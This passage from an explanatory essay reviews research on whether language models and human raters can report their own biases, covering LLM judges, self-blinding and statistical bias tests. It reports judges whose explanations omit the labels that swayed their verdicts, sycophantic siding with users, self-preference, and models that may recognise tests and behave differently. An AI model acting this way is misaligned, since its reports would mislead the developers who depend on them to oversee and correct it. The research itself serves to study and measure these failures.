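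Ruth, the rater who supports rent control, may be wrong when she says she can be fair, but she is basing that on how she remembers reacting to past arguments about housing. A model usually begins each conversation with no record of earlier ones, so it has to base its answer on something other than memories of how it behaved.

Models' descriptions of their own neutrality probably come partly from writing about AI in their training text. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) suggests that models' self-descriptions mostly reflect a shared picture of AI assistants, because their usual training doesn't reward them for keeping track of their own tendencies. It also suggests that a tendency across many situations isn't represented in any single run of a model. If a model acting as a judge favours one party in 60% of comparisons, that figure emerges only over many separate verdicts,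 so the model can't look it up while producing one of them.

Training can also directly shape how a chatbot describes its politics. Suppose a user asks about a chatbot's politics, and raters compare the replies "I don't take sides" and "I lean slightly left". If most raters prefer the first reply, RLHF will make it more common. The raters can judge only how the reply sounds, not whether it is true, so training could make a chatbot better at describing itself as neutral without making it more neutral.

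### Questionnaires compared with behaviour

Earlier studies had mostly given models personality questionnaires written for people, so a mismatch between their answers and their behaviour might only have meant that the questions didn't suit chatbots. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things chatbots do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times. Their answers were very consistent and revealed five traits, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity.

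The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests five times each, which produced 2,500 responses. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these for the same five traits, and three LLM judges rated all 2,500. If the self-descriptions were accurate, the models that described themselves as most guarded should also have seemed most guarded to the human raters.

| Trait | Correlation of self-report with human ratings | Correlation of LLM judges' ratings with human ratings |
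|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.18). Disagreement among the human raters doesn't explain why it was so low. Contreras estimated that, given how reliable the ratings were, perfectly accurate self-reports would have correlated with them at 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the trait.

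Self-reports didn't predict guardedness, even though it was the trait people rated most reliably. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it as much more guarded. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it as slightly more guarded than average.

Verbosity is a partial exception. Its correlation of 0.40 was about 71% of the highest the ratings allowed, although with only 25 models the confidence interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity correlated only weakly with how many words a model wrote (0.12). The verbosity items covered disclaimers, preambles and unrequested offers of help, and the clearest link was with how often a model made such offers (0.35). So models may be able to report, roughly, that they volunteer more than people ask for. Contreras suggests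 that training attaches more moral weight to caution than to elaboration, which could lead models to describe themselves as careful whether or not they are.

This exception wouldn't help a developer much, even though a preference for long answers is a known fault in LLM judges. A model's correct description of its own answers as wordy doesn't show whether it favours wordy answers from other models.

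The question format also mattered. Most items were statements that models rated from 1 to 5, but 60 were scenarios in which they picked their most likely response. The models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated, even when the questions were about the same kind of behaviour. Some of the gap between self-report and behaviour may therefore come from how models respond to questionnaires in general.

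Checking a model's self-description against an LLM judge could give false reassurance. Self-reports of responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. The difference was only just significant (p = 0.04), and Contreras didn't correct for multiple comparisons, so it is a reason for caution but not an established result.

### Advice and altruism

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) tried to match the questions more closely to the behaviour. They turned statements from psychological questionnaires into statements about giving advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented". They used each statement to generate scenarios in which a user had to choose between two actions. In one, the user had five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hadn't checked their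 savings or work schedule. xAI's Grok 4 recommended booking it, while all the human annotators preferred to wait.

The comparison of self-reports with advice used only scenarios that divided the annotators, so that models weren't simply following an obvious social norm. All 25 models rated themselves below the midpoint of the impulsiveness scale, but most recommended the impulsive action more than half the time.

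Those two results don't strictly contradict each other. A model could reject a general rule of acting without thinking and still favour quick action in close cases, especially since the researchers made it choose one action and answer in no more than two sentences. The more important finding is that self-ratings often failed to predict which models were more impulsive, empathetic or assertive. Some models even tended to follow a statement less often when they agreed with it more strongly.

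*Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (Andric, 2025) found a stronger relationship for altruism. Twenty-four models rated themselves on 15 statements, then made forced choices in 17 scenarios, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it or donate it. Models that rated themselves as more altruistic tended to choose the altruistic option more often, but the correlation of 0.36 was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

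This result is only weak evidence of a relationship, but it doesn't show that there is none. If the true correlation were 0.36, a study of 24 models would fail to detect it more than half the time, and detecting it reliably would take nearly 60 models. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, keeping the 50 with the best self-ratings would lower the share who are unacceptable from 30% to about 20% if the correlation were 0.36, but only to between 27% and 28% if it were 0.09.

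Andric also reports that the models rated themselves 77.5% altruistic but acted altruistically only 65.6% of the time. The first figure is an average rating of 5.65 out of 7, converted into a percentage. This conversion is questionable because a model that agrees fairly strongly that it is altruistic hasn't predicted how many of 17 dilemmas it will resolve altruistically. The conversion affects the size of the gap but not the correlation.

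### Predicting their own discrimination

Blandfort and Pawar came closest to testing what a developer would want to know about bias. They asked models to predict their own behaviour in different situations, then compared the predictions with measured behaviour. They mainly wanted to know whether a model can say where it is likely to go wrong, rather than which model goes wrong most often.

One of their nine tests, DiscrimEval, measures demographic bias. Models made yes-or-no decisions about people seeking, for example, a loan, a job or parole. The researchers varied the person's demographic details and measured how much each model's rate of favourable decisions differed from its rate for a 40-year-old white man. The models also predicted these differences, in some cases after seeing the exact questions.

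| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with measured bias (DiscrimEval) | Average correlation across tests |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked about itself, given a description | −0.11 | 0.04 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, given a description | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Model asked about itself, shown the exact questions | 0.26 | 0.24 |
| Model asked about AI agents in general, shown the exact questions | 0.26 | 0.28 |
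| Other models asked about themselves, shown the exact questions | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Models could not say where they would discriminate when given only a description of the situation. Their predictions improved when they saw the exact questions, but improved just as much when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" instead of the model itself. The improvement therefore seems to come from reading the questions carefully, not from access to their own tendencies. Across all the tests, a model's predictions matched its own behaviour hardly any better than they matched other models' behaviour (correlations of 0.27 and 0.25).

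The models did have individual differences to describe, since they differed from one another more on DiscrimEval than on most of the other tests. Blandfort and Pawar also found a small sign of self-knowledge. After they adjusted for how other models behaved on average, a model's predictions from the exact questions still added a little information about its own bias (correlation 0.15, confidence interval 0.05 to 0.26). They warn that a good reading of the questions could produce the same result. The finding also rests on only five models, two of them tested in two settings, because the bias measurements for the rest were too noisy.

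Models made more flattering predictions about themselves than about AI agents in general. On six tests of harmful behaviour, models given a description predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. This gap resembles that of the mock jurors who conceded that a damaging article would sway other people but not them. In a test of whether models abandon a correct answer when a user pushes back, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would do so 0% of the time in every subject. The flattering shift didn't appear on DiscrimEval, perhaps because models there predicted a difference between two groups, not how often they would do something plainly wrong.

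Asking a model about AI in general gets a more candid answer than asking it about itself, but the answer can't show which of two candidates is less biased. Asking jurors about other jurors has the same limitation.

### Explaining a single verdict

A developer might instead ask an LLM judge to explain each verdict, as judges often do anyway, and look for signs of bias in the explanations. To test whether the explanations reveal what influenced a verdict, a researcher needs to know of an influence that the judge should mention.

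*The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) introduced such influences by putting false labels in prompts. The researchers asked OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose the better one in each of 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of short stories, and to say briefly why. The prompt also stated, for example, that one answer dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. The researchers then swapped the labels and asked again, leaving the answers unchanged.

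GPT-4o chose the first factual answer in 72% of pairs when that answer was labelled 2025 and in 42% when it was labelled 1950, a "verdict shift" of 30 points. Labelling one answer as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source produced a shift of 18 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly less sensitive, and the date labels produced shifts of 16 points on factual answers and 4 on stories. Some of the smaller results could easily be chance, since a shift of 3 or 4 points means a net change in only three or four pairs.

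The explanations cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness, and none mentioned a label as a reason. Many of these explanations may have been accurate, because the judge would have chosen the same answer whatever the label. But a shift of 30 points means that at least 30 of GPT-4o's 100 verdicts changed with the dates, and the explanations for those verdicts didn't mention the dates.

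A date can be relevant, since a science answer from 1950 might well be out of date. The prompt also didn't tell the judges to ignore the labels, although *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that telling models to be neutral usually did nothing to reduce their preference for themselves. But a judge with a good reason to use the date could have stated that reason. A developer who read only the explanations would have concluded that the dates had not affected the judgments.

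*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with six models and more kinds of label, including the supposed author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. The results only partly confirm the earlier finding. Most of the models rarely or never mentioned the labels, but Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B often mentioned some of them when comparing factual answers.

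| Judge | Labels | Material | Verdict shift (points) | Explanations that mentioned the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 30 | 0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 37 | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 2025 or 1950 | Factual answers | 32 | 57% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2025 or 1950 | Stories | 71 | 0% |
| Qwen3 235B | Educated or uneducated author | Stories | 74 | 13% |
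| Gemma 3 27B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 0 | 25% |
| Qwen3 235B | Black or white author | Factual answers | 3 | 46% |

The models' explanations didn't reliably show which labels had affected their verdicts. The author's ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3 235B's explanations but hardly changed its choices. When the model compared stories, the author's education changed its choices greatly but appeared in only 13% of its explanations.

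Gender labels shifted the AI judges' verdicts only slightly and in no consistent direction, and no explanation mentioned gender. Leaving it out was therefore accurate, at least on these tasks. But most explanations also left out the author's age, which did affect the verdicts.

An LLM judge's explanation can also change when its verdict doesn't. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) asked LLM judges to compare two summaries, one by a language model and one by an older method. The summaries' sources were labelled correctly, incorrectly or with a meaningless badge. The paper reports substantial rationalisation, meaning that the wording of the explanation moved towards the label even when the judge picked the same summary. Judges were more consistent when they had to write notes with quoted evidence before stating a preference.

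### What models can describe accurately

Some research suggests that models can report on their own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic choices or writing insecure code, with no description of it. The models could then describe the behaviour. For example, a model trained to write insecure code said that its code was insecure.

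This is better evidence of self-knowledge than a correct answer to a general questionnaire, because the models couldn't have found the answer in ordinary text about AI assistants. But the training had given them a strong, distinctive tendency. Someone who has deliberately trained a judge to favour one party might be able to get it to report that bias. A slight, unintended slant is probably much harder for a model to report, and the model may also have learned to call itself neutral.

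Blandfort and Pawar cite two other studies. Binder and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict features of their own responses, and interpreted the results as evidence that models have privileged access to themselves. Lindsey (2025), at Anthropic, reported a form of introspection about a model's internal activity that was stronger in more capable models. Both studies concern single responses. A model might detect something about the answer it is producing and still be unable to report accurately how often it favours one side over a thousand answers.

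A developer could try to teach a judge this ability by training it on its past verdicts. Blandfort and Pawar did something similar with four models. The models got better at predicting the behaviour in the training records, but the training also changed that behaviour, so they were partly describing how they used to behave. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour.

A claim of impartiality requires a model to be able to recognise an influence that its instructions tell it to exclude. None of the work by Betley, Binder or Lindsey tests this ability. The most relevant evidence is the small signal on DiscrimEval and the occasional mentions of labels by Gemma and Qwen.

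Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, suggest that models have some "awareness" of their political stereotypes, but their experiment doesn't show this because they didn't ask the models to describe those stereotypes. They had eight models answer a political questionnaire while playing people who spoke various languages, and then answer it in those languages. For most models, the two methods moved the answers in similar ways. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, gave more right-wing and authoritarian answers both when playing a Czech speaker and when answering in Czech. This shows that the model's stereotypes are fairly consistent.

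### Do newer models describe themselves better?

Most of these studies used models that their developers have since replaced or surpassed. The label experiments used the oldest models as judges, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and 2.5 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku, Llama 3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B. Andric's most recent models included GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, and Taubenfeld and colleagues tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Contreras used models available in early 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

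Blandfort and Pawar tested the most recent group of models in the summer of 2026, which included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro and six smaller models. OpenAI and Anthropic have already released stronger models.

The comparison of leading and smaller models gives little reason to think that greater capability alone makes self-reports more accurate. On the four tests that allowed a fair comparison, including DiscrimEval, the three leading models' self-reports were about as inaccurate as those of the smaller models. The difference in correlation was 0.02 (confidence interval −0.12 to 0.17), so a modest improvement is still possible. The leading models whose self-reports improved when they reasoned before answering also got better at predicting what AI agents in general would do, so they seemed to have gained a better understanding of AI models in general rather than of themselves.

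Newer models may also be harder to check. Some of the leading ones never misbehaved on certain tests, so there was no misbehaviour to compare with their predictions. Blandfort and Pawar could not tell whether these models were safe in those situations or had recognised the tests and changed their behaviour. A developer would have the same doubt about a judge that described itself as neutral and passed an obvious test of neutrality.

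## Can an AI model ignore information when told to?

Suppose a developer asks an LLM judge to compare two answers about rent control, and the prompt includes the name of the party each answer comes from. The developer could add "ignore the party names" and check whether the model complies by giving it the same comparison in separate conversations, some with the names and some without. Any difference beyond the model's ordinary random variation must come from the names. This is very hard to check with a human rater, who can't unread the names.

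In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) ran this test with race and gender. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

### The same decision with and without the facts

The scenarios came from DiscrimEval, the set of yes-or-no decisions that Blandfort and Pawar also used. Christian and Mazor dropped five of the 70 scenarios, including two in which "yes" was bad for the person. They put the rest into fixed templates because a language model had written the originals, and its wording varied with race and gender. In a scenario about military recruiting, for example, the model had called a 60-year-old white woman "elderly" and a 60-year-old Hispanic woman "young".

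Each of the remaining 65 scenarios had eight versions, one for each combination of gender (man or woman) and race (Asian, Black, Hispanic or white), which made 520 prompts. A ninth, "blinded" version of each scenario left out race and gender and called the person "they".

The researchers measured how strongly a model favoured "yes" by its log odds, also called logits:

log odds = ln(P(yes) / P(no))

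A score of 0 means that the model is equally likely to say yes or no. The distance is how far each answer's score is from the same model's score on the blinded version, in either direction. If the blinded answer is 50% yes, a distance of 3.85 means the other answer is about 98% or 2% yes. But the same distance also separates 99.99% from 99.5%, a difference that would hardly ever change a decision, so these figures don't show how many people would have got a different answer.

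| Instruction | GPT-4.1: average distance | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, shown later in the same conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

Every instruction moved both models further from their blinded answers, the ones they give when they don't have the information. The most direct request, to say what they would have decided without the information, moved them furthest. Some of the extra distance may come from the added sentence itself, since rewording a question can change a model's odds even if the new words have nothing to do with race, but either way the instructions didn't recover the blinded answers.

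### How bias can fall while the answers get worse

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between demographic groups, which are a more familiar measure. However, both models still favoured Black people under the first three instructions, and Qwen still favoured women. With the redacted version, neither model showed a significant difference by race or gender.

Both results can be true because a group difference compares people with one another, while the distance compares each answer with the blinded one. Suppose a model's blinded log odds of approving a loan are 0. With no instruction, the log odds are 0 for white applicants and 1 for Black applicants. If an instruction raises both to 4, the group difference disappears, but the model now approves the loan 98% of the time, compared with 50% when blinded.

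Asking the models what they would have decided without the information made them much more likely to say yes, especially in cases where they had said no without seeing it. Perhaps the mention of race and gender made saying no look risky. Mock jurors told to disregard pretrial publicity also seemed to become more lenient overall.

Biases in different scenarios can also cancel out. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 originally favoured men by 0.67 logits on average. When asked to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favoured women by 1.95. If the correction fell short in another scenario, the overall average could be near zero even though the model was still biased in both.

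When an LLM judge compares answers, changing its scores erratically from case to case does more harm than shifting every score by the same amount. A developer who looked only at group averages wouldn't see the erratic changes.

### Asking a copy that never saw the facts

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. In what they call "self-blinding", a model could remove the person's race and gender from the prompt, ask the copy to decide, and use its answer.

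With no instruction about bias, GPT-4.1 used the tool 3% of the time and Qwen never did. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 used it 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked what they would have decided without that information, GPT-4.1 used it 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. When told not to discriminate, both models almost never used it.

The models also made mistakes when removing the information. When trying to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 never stated either one to its copy, but a third of its calls still contained gendered pronouns, as did 78% of Qwen's. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

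The researchers gave both models a properly blinded answer to see whether they would accept it. Both overwhelmingly followed it. Their answers were closer to the blinded ones than with no instruction, and no longer significantly favoured any group. This result is partly guaranteed, since a model that always copies the blinded answer will always match it. But the models could have given a different answer, and they sometimes did in the next experiment.

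### Taking the user's side

The researchers wrote 60 disputes between two people, such as roommates who disagree about cleaning. Every prompt gave both people's accounts in full and asked which side the model would take. Only the order and labels of the accounts varied, with each account sometimes labeled "my side" and sometimes "their side".

Qwen's support for an account rose by 16.1 logits when the account was relabelled as the user's own, and GPT-4.1's rose by 9.3. Qwen remained strongly biased towards the user under every instruction. Most instructions reduced GPT-4.1's bias, but "Do not be sycophantic or biased in my favor" reversed it, and the model favoured the other person by 5.9 logits.

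A blinded copy, which saw labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q", reduced bias much more than instructions alone. Qwen followed the copy's verdict 85% of the time and GPT-4.1 79%. Both were more willing to follow it when it favoured the user, so some bias remained.

The evidence doesn't establish that the models were sometimes "knowingly" sycophantic, as Christian and Mazor conclude from cases where a model sided with the user after seeing an unbiased answer. GPT-4.1 overrode 24% of the verdicts against the user, but also 17% of those in the user's favour, so most of its overrides probably had some other cause. The model could also still see which side was the user's when it read the copy's verdict, so whatever had biased its original answer could have affected this one too. The method is still useful in practice because each override leaves a record that a developer can count and examine.

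People also struggle to imagine not knowing something they know. In research on hindsight bias, people who have learned how something turned out misjudge what they would have thought beforehand, even when researchers tell them to avoid the error. People and models may have this difficulty for different reasons. Some mock jurors seem to use forbidden evidence on purpose, but these experiments don't show that the models used race and gender on purpose. The remedy for models also isn't available for people, since nobody can consult a copy of Ruth who hasn't read the party names.

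### What the copy still knows

A blinded copy of a model lacks the facts removed from its prompt, but it has had the same training. If training has given an LLM judge a slant against rent control, its copy will have the same slant even when the party names are hidden. Self-blinding therefore works much better against bias from labels and personal details than against bias about the subject itself.

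Instructions don't reliably suppress what a model learned in training either. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nine models forecasting questions and told them to use only what they could have known before January 2023. Some questions were about events covered in the models' training data, and others were about later events. If the instruction had fully worked, the models should have done about equally well on both sets, but it closed only 48% of the gap between them. It closed 91% of the gap for business questions and 33% for politics and geopolitics.

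A comparison of two models suggests that the later questions were not simply harder. On questions from the last three months of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an average squared error of 0.136, compared with 0.204 for GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September 2024. The two models did about equally well on questions whose answers could not have been in either model's training data.

Models trained to reason at length had larger gaps than the others (0.097 compared with 0.067), even though 98.8% of their written reasoning didn't mention later events. A developer who read that reasoning would have thought the instruction had worked. Explanations from LLM judges can mislead in the same way when they omit the label that swayed the judge.

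### Favouring one's own work

LLM judges often compare answers from several models, possibly including their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* tested whether what a model is told about its identity affects its judgements. Without being told which model it was, GPT-4o didn't reliably identify itself when accessed through OpenAI's API, and it showed no preference between the names "GPT" and "Gemini". When told in one line that it was ChatGPT, it matched the names with good and bad words in GPT's favour 94% of the time, compared with 0.2% when told it was Gemini.

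The same statements affected more practical judgements, such as ratings of a job candidate who had praised one model and dismissed another. Differences in average ratings were mostly under a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, but they were consistent. The models favoured the option linked to their assigned identity an estimated 65.6% of the time. When the researchers repeated six of the twelve experiments and told the models to be "neutral and unbiased", the figure was 64.9%. The bias was unchanged in five of the six and slightly smaller in the other.

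Judges also respond to other models' reputations. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge 30 blog posts that the three models had written, with true, false or no author labels. False labels changed a model's share of "best post" votes by up to 50 percentage points and its quality ratings by up to 12. The name "Claude" generally helped a post and "Gemini" hurt it, even when Gemini was the judge. Gemini chose its own posts 45% of the time without labels, but only 11% of the time when the labels were correct. The exact figures are not very reliable because the study used only ten titles and three judges. Using real model names also makes it hard to separate self-preference from the effect of reputation.

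Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the two by using only the labels "your own selection" and "another language model". Their ten judges included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model had picked 20 story elements from the same list of 200, so the judges had no writing style to recognise. The same selections scored 0.43 points higher out of seven when labelled as the judge's own. Without labels, the judges showed no clear preference for their own selections once the researchers had adjusted for quality and for how high each judge tended to score, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

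Hiding the author's name may not stop a model from favouring its own answers when it judges ordinary prose. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered 620 questions from doctors, and each then ranked all eight unlabelled answers to each question. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the difference was almost three positions. Revealing the names reduced the average difference by only 0.09 positions.

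This may not be favouritism, since a model that prefers thorough answers will tend both to write them and to rank them highly, whoever wrote them. Doctors hadn't finished their review, so it is unclear which judges were right. The names may have made little difference because some judges, such as GPT-4o, couldn't identify their own names. Whatever the cause, the result is a problem for a developer choosing between models, because a judge can tilt the ranking towards its own model without knowing who wrote the answers.

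### Naming the feature to ignore

Newer judges often respond better to a warning about a particular feature. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave judges pairs of answers in which the wrong one cited invented experts and studies. A warning about this kind of bias raised accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 51.0% to 74.8% for Google's smaller Gemma 4. Warnings about some other biases did little, and a few made results slightly worse.

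The test can't distinguish a judge that has learned to ignore citations from one that has started to penalise them. The wrong answer always had the citations, so a judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100%.

*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) found a different side effect: telling a model to ignore citations can make it declare a tie even when one answer is better. In one set of answer pairs with the same content, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 86% of the time. Strict instructions to ignore citations removed such preferences. Another test used 100 pairs in which the answer without citations had more complete reasoning, which both human annotators confirmed for 91 of them. Under the strictest instruction, GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time and otherwise nearly always declared a tie.

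That instruction pushed judges towards ties and was meant as a stress test. But a milder instruction to put correctness first still led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to declare a tie in 28.5% of cases. Training a reward model on these verdicts would discard much of the information about which answers were better.

The judges did much better when they rewrote both answers without the citations and then compared the rewritten versions in a separate call. The three main judges, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash, chose the better answer at least 97% of the time. This cost between five and six times as much as a single call. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the judges also noted missing support while rewriting, so part of the judging happened in that step.

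### Judges that can check for themselves

Some newer judges can run code, query databases and inspect files before giving a verdict, but misleading information in the prompt can still change their verdicts. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested four judges, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on five sets of tasks. They added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that a judge had got right without it.

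In one task, an AI agent had to move 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge checked the database, found all 200 records and passed the work. When given a note that the agent had failed, the judge ran similar checks, found the same 200 records and wrote that the evidence "strongly indicates" success. It still failed the work, deferring to the expert.

Brown and colleagues classified 67% to 75% of the two Claude judges' harmful reversals as cases where the judge reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it. The smaller open models more often invented a problem or stopped checking too early. The Claude judges were also more likely to give in after longer investigations, although this may only be because difficult cases took longer and left more room for doubt.

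Deferring to an expert isn't always a mistake, and the researchers initially didn't tell these judges to ignore the note. The closest test of whether a model can ignore information when told to came when they warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and told it to reach its own conclusion. The share of its correct verdicts that it changed to wrong ones after seeing the note fell from 18% to 5%. But the share of its wrong verdicts that the note led it to correct also fell, from 30% to 12%.

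Suppose this judge would get 80 of 100 cases right on its own, and every note contradicts it. It would get about 72 right with the notes and 78 with the notes and the warning, both worse than without the notes. If the notes came from a reviewer who was always right, and the judge changed its mind at the same rates, it would get 86 right without the warning and only about 82 with it. So whether the warning helps depends on how reliable the notes are, which the developer would have to find out separately.

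## What can be used besides a claim of impartiality?

A developer can test a rater for political bias with matched pairs. For example, it could take a chatbot's summary of a senator's speech on housing and make two versions, one calling the senator a Democrat and the other a Republican. If the task is to score how clear the summary is, both versions deserve the same score, so the developer can test for bias without knowing what that score should be.

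Raters who recognise a pair can repeat their earlier score, so the developer should mix the versions into ordinary work and leave a week or two between the two versions of each pair. Half the raters should see the Democratic version first. Otherwise, raters who grow stricter over time would appear to prefer whichever party came first.

### How many pairs are enough?

Say a rater gives different scores to the two versions in 40 pairs and favours the Democratic version in 26 of them, or 65%. An unbiased rater would favour each side half the time on average, with a standard error of:

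√(0.5 × 0.5 / 40) ≈ 0.08

The result is 15 points from an even split, or about 1.9 standard errors. Roughly 8% of unbiased raters would get a result at least this lopsided in either direction, so it is suggestive but not enough to justify dismissing anyone.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rater who really does favour one side 65% of the time, using the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs about 85 pairs:

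n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.65 × 0.35)) / 0.15]² ≈ 85

The number rises quickly for weaker slants. The times and costs below assume one minute per judgement and rater pay of $20 an hour.

| How often the rater favours one side | Pairs needed | Rater's time | Cost per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 47 | 1.6 hours | $31 |
| 65% | 85 | 2.8 hours | $57 |
| 60% | 194 | 6.5 hours | $129 |
| 55% | 783 | 26 hours | $522 |

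These counts leave out pairs with equal scores, which also matter. If a rater scores 200 pairs, gives equal scores in 160 and splits the other 40 pairs 26 to 14, the party changes few of their scores. The developer should look at the average gap in scores as well as the share of pairs.

Testing many people also produces false alarms. If a developer tested 1,000 unbiased raters at the 5% level, it would wrongly flag about 50. Retesting those 50 with new pairs would leave only two or three flagged, but a retest would also clear about a fifth of the biased raters whom the first test had caught.

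Even with these errors, the test does much better than the questions discussed so far. In the earlier example of 100 applicants, suppose the 30 biased ones each favour one side 65% of the time. With 85 pairs per applicant, the developer would catch about 24 of them and wrongly reject three or four of the 70 fair ones. About 8% of the remaining applicants would be biased, compared with 30% of the original pool and about 17% after screening with a good set of attitude questions.

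That calculation assumes raters behave the same way in the test as in the rest of their work. The labelling studies described earlier didn't test whether people who do well on matched pairs later label more fairly. But the test at least samples the behaviour the developer cares about.

A developer that only wants to know whether its raters lean as a group needs far fewer judgments from each rater. If 100 raters each judge ten pairs, the pooled result has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, or slightly more if raters differ a lot. That is enough to detect a shared slant of about five points. It wouldn't show which raters were responsible, but a reward model learns the shared slant.

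Swapping a party's name tests only the effect of the name. Ruth, the rater who supports rent control, dislikes certain arguments no matter who makes them. To test her, the developer would have to write mirrored answers, perhaps one for rent control and one against it, each with one unsourced claim. These answers differ in more than a name, so someone has to judge whether their flaws are equally serious. The developer could ask supporters and opponents of rent control to check this before using the pair.

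### Estimating bias from ordinary work

If several raters judge the same items, a statistical model can estimate each person's bias without any special test items. A simple version is:

score = quality of the answer + (rater's slant × side the answer favours) + random error

The side is +1 for an answer that supports rent control and −1 for one that opposes it. If Ruth consistently scores supportive answers higher than her colleagues do, and opposing ones lower, the model gives her a positive slant and subtracts it from her scores.

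*Detecting Stance in Media on Global Warming* (Luo, Card and Jurafsky, 2020) used a more elaborate version. Its 398 raters judged whether passages from American news articles agreed with, disagreed with or were neutral about the claim that global warming is a serious concern. There were 2,050 passages, and eight raters judged each one. The model estimated the probability of each label for every passage, each rater's tendency to choose certain labels, and how much that tendency affected the rater's answers.

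Luo and colleagues also tested whether the raters' backgrounds affected their labels. Republicans were about 1.05 times as likely as other raters to label a passage as agreeing that global warming is serious. The researchers had expected this, because someone who doubts the threat may see a mild statement about it as alarmist. A developer that assumed Republicans would choose the label closest to their own views would have corrected their answers in the wrong direction.

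The corrected labels were useful for training. A language model trained on the estimated probabilities did significantly better in validation than one trained only on the most likely labels. The best model matched the final labels 75% of the time, compared with an estimated 71% for people. However, the researchers' own model produced those labels, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels were free of bias.

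All such models must assume something about the true answer. Luo and colleagues estimated the label that a "typical worker" would choose, so a bias that most workers shared would count as correct. The simple equation above has the same problem. If every rater gives supportive answers 5 and critical ones 4, the supportive answers may really be one point better, or all the raters may have a slant of half a point. Both explanations fit the scores perfectly, and more scores from the same raters wouldn't help decide between them.

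The developer can avoid this problem by assuming that the raters' slants average zero, which is reasonable only if it has chosen a balanced group. It can also include matched pairs, where it knows the true difference is zero, or use scores from someone it trusts more.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, took the last approach to measure whether LLM judges favour their own answers. A judge might score its own answers highly because they are good or because it is lenient to everyone, so the researchers used human scores to separate these explanations from favouritism. Leaving out a few terms, their model is:

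judge's score = leniency + (b × human score) + self-bias, if the answer is the judge's own + family bias, if it comes from a related model

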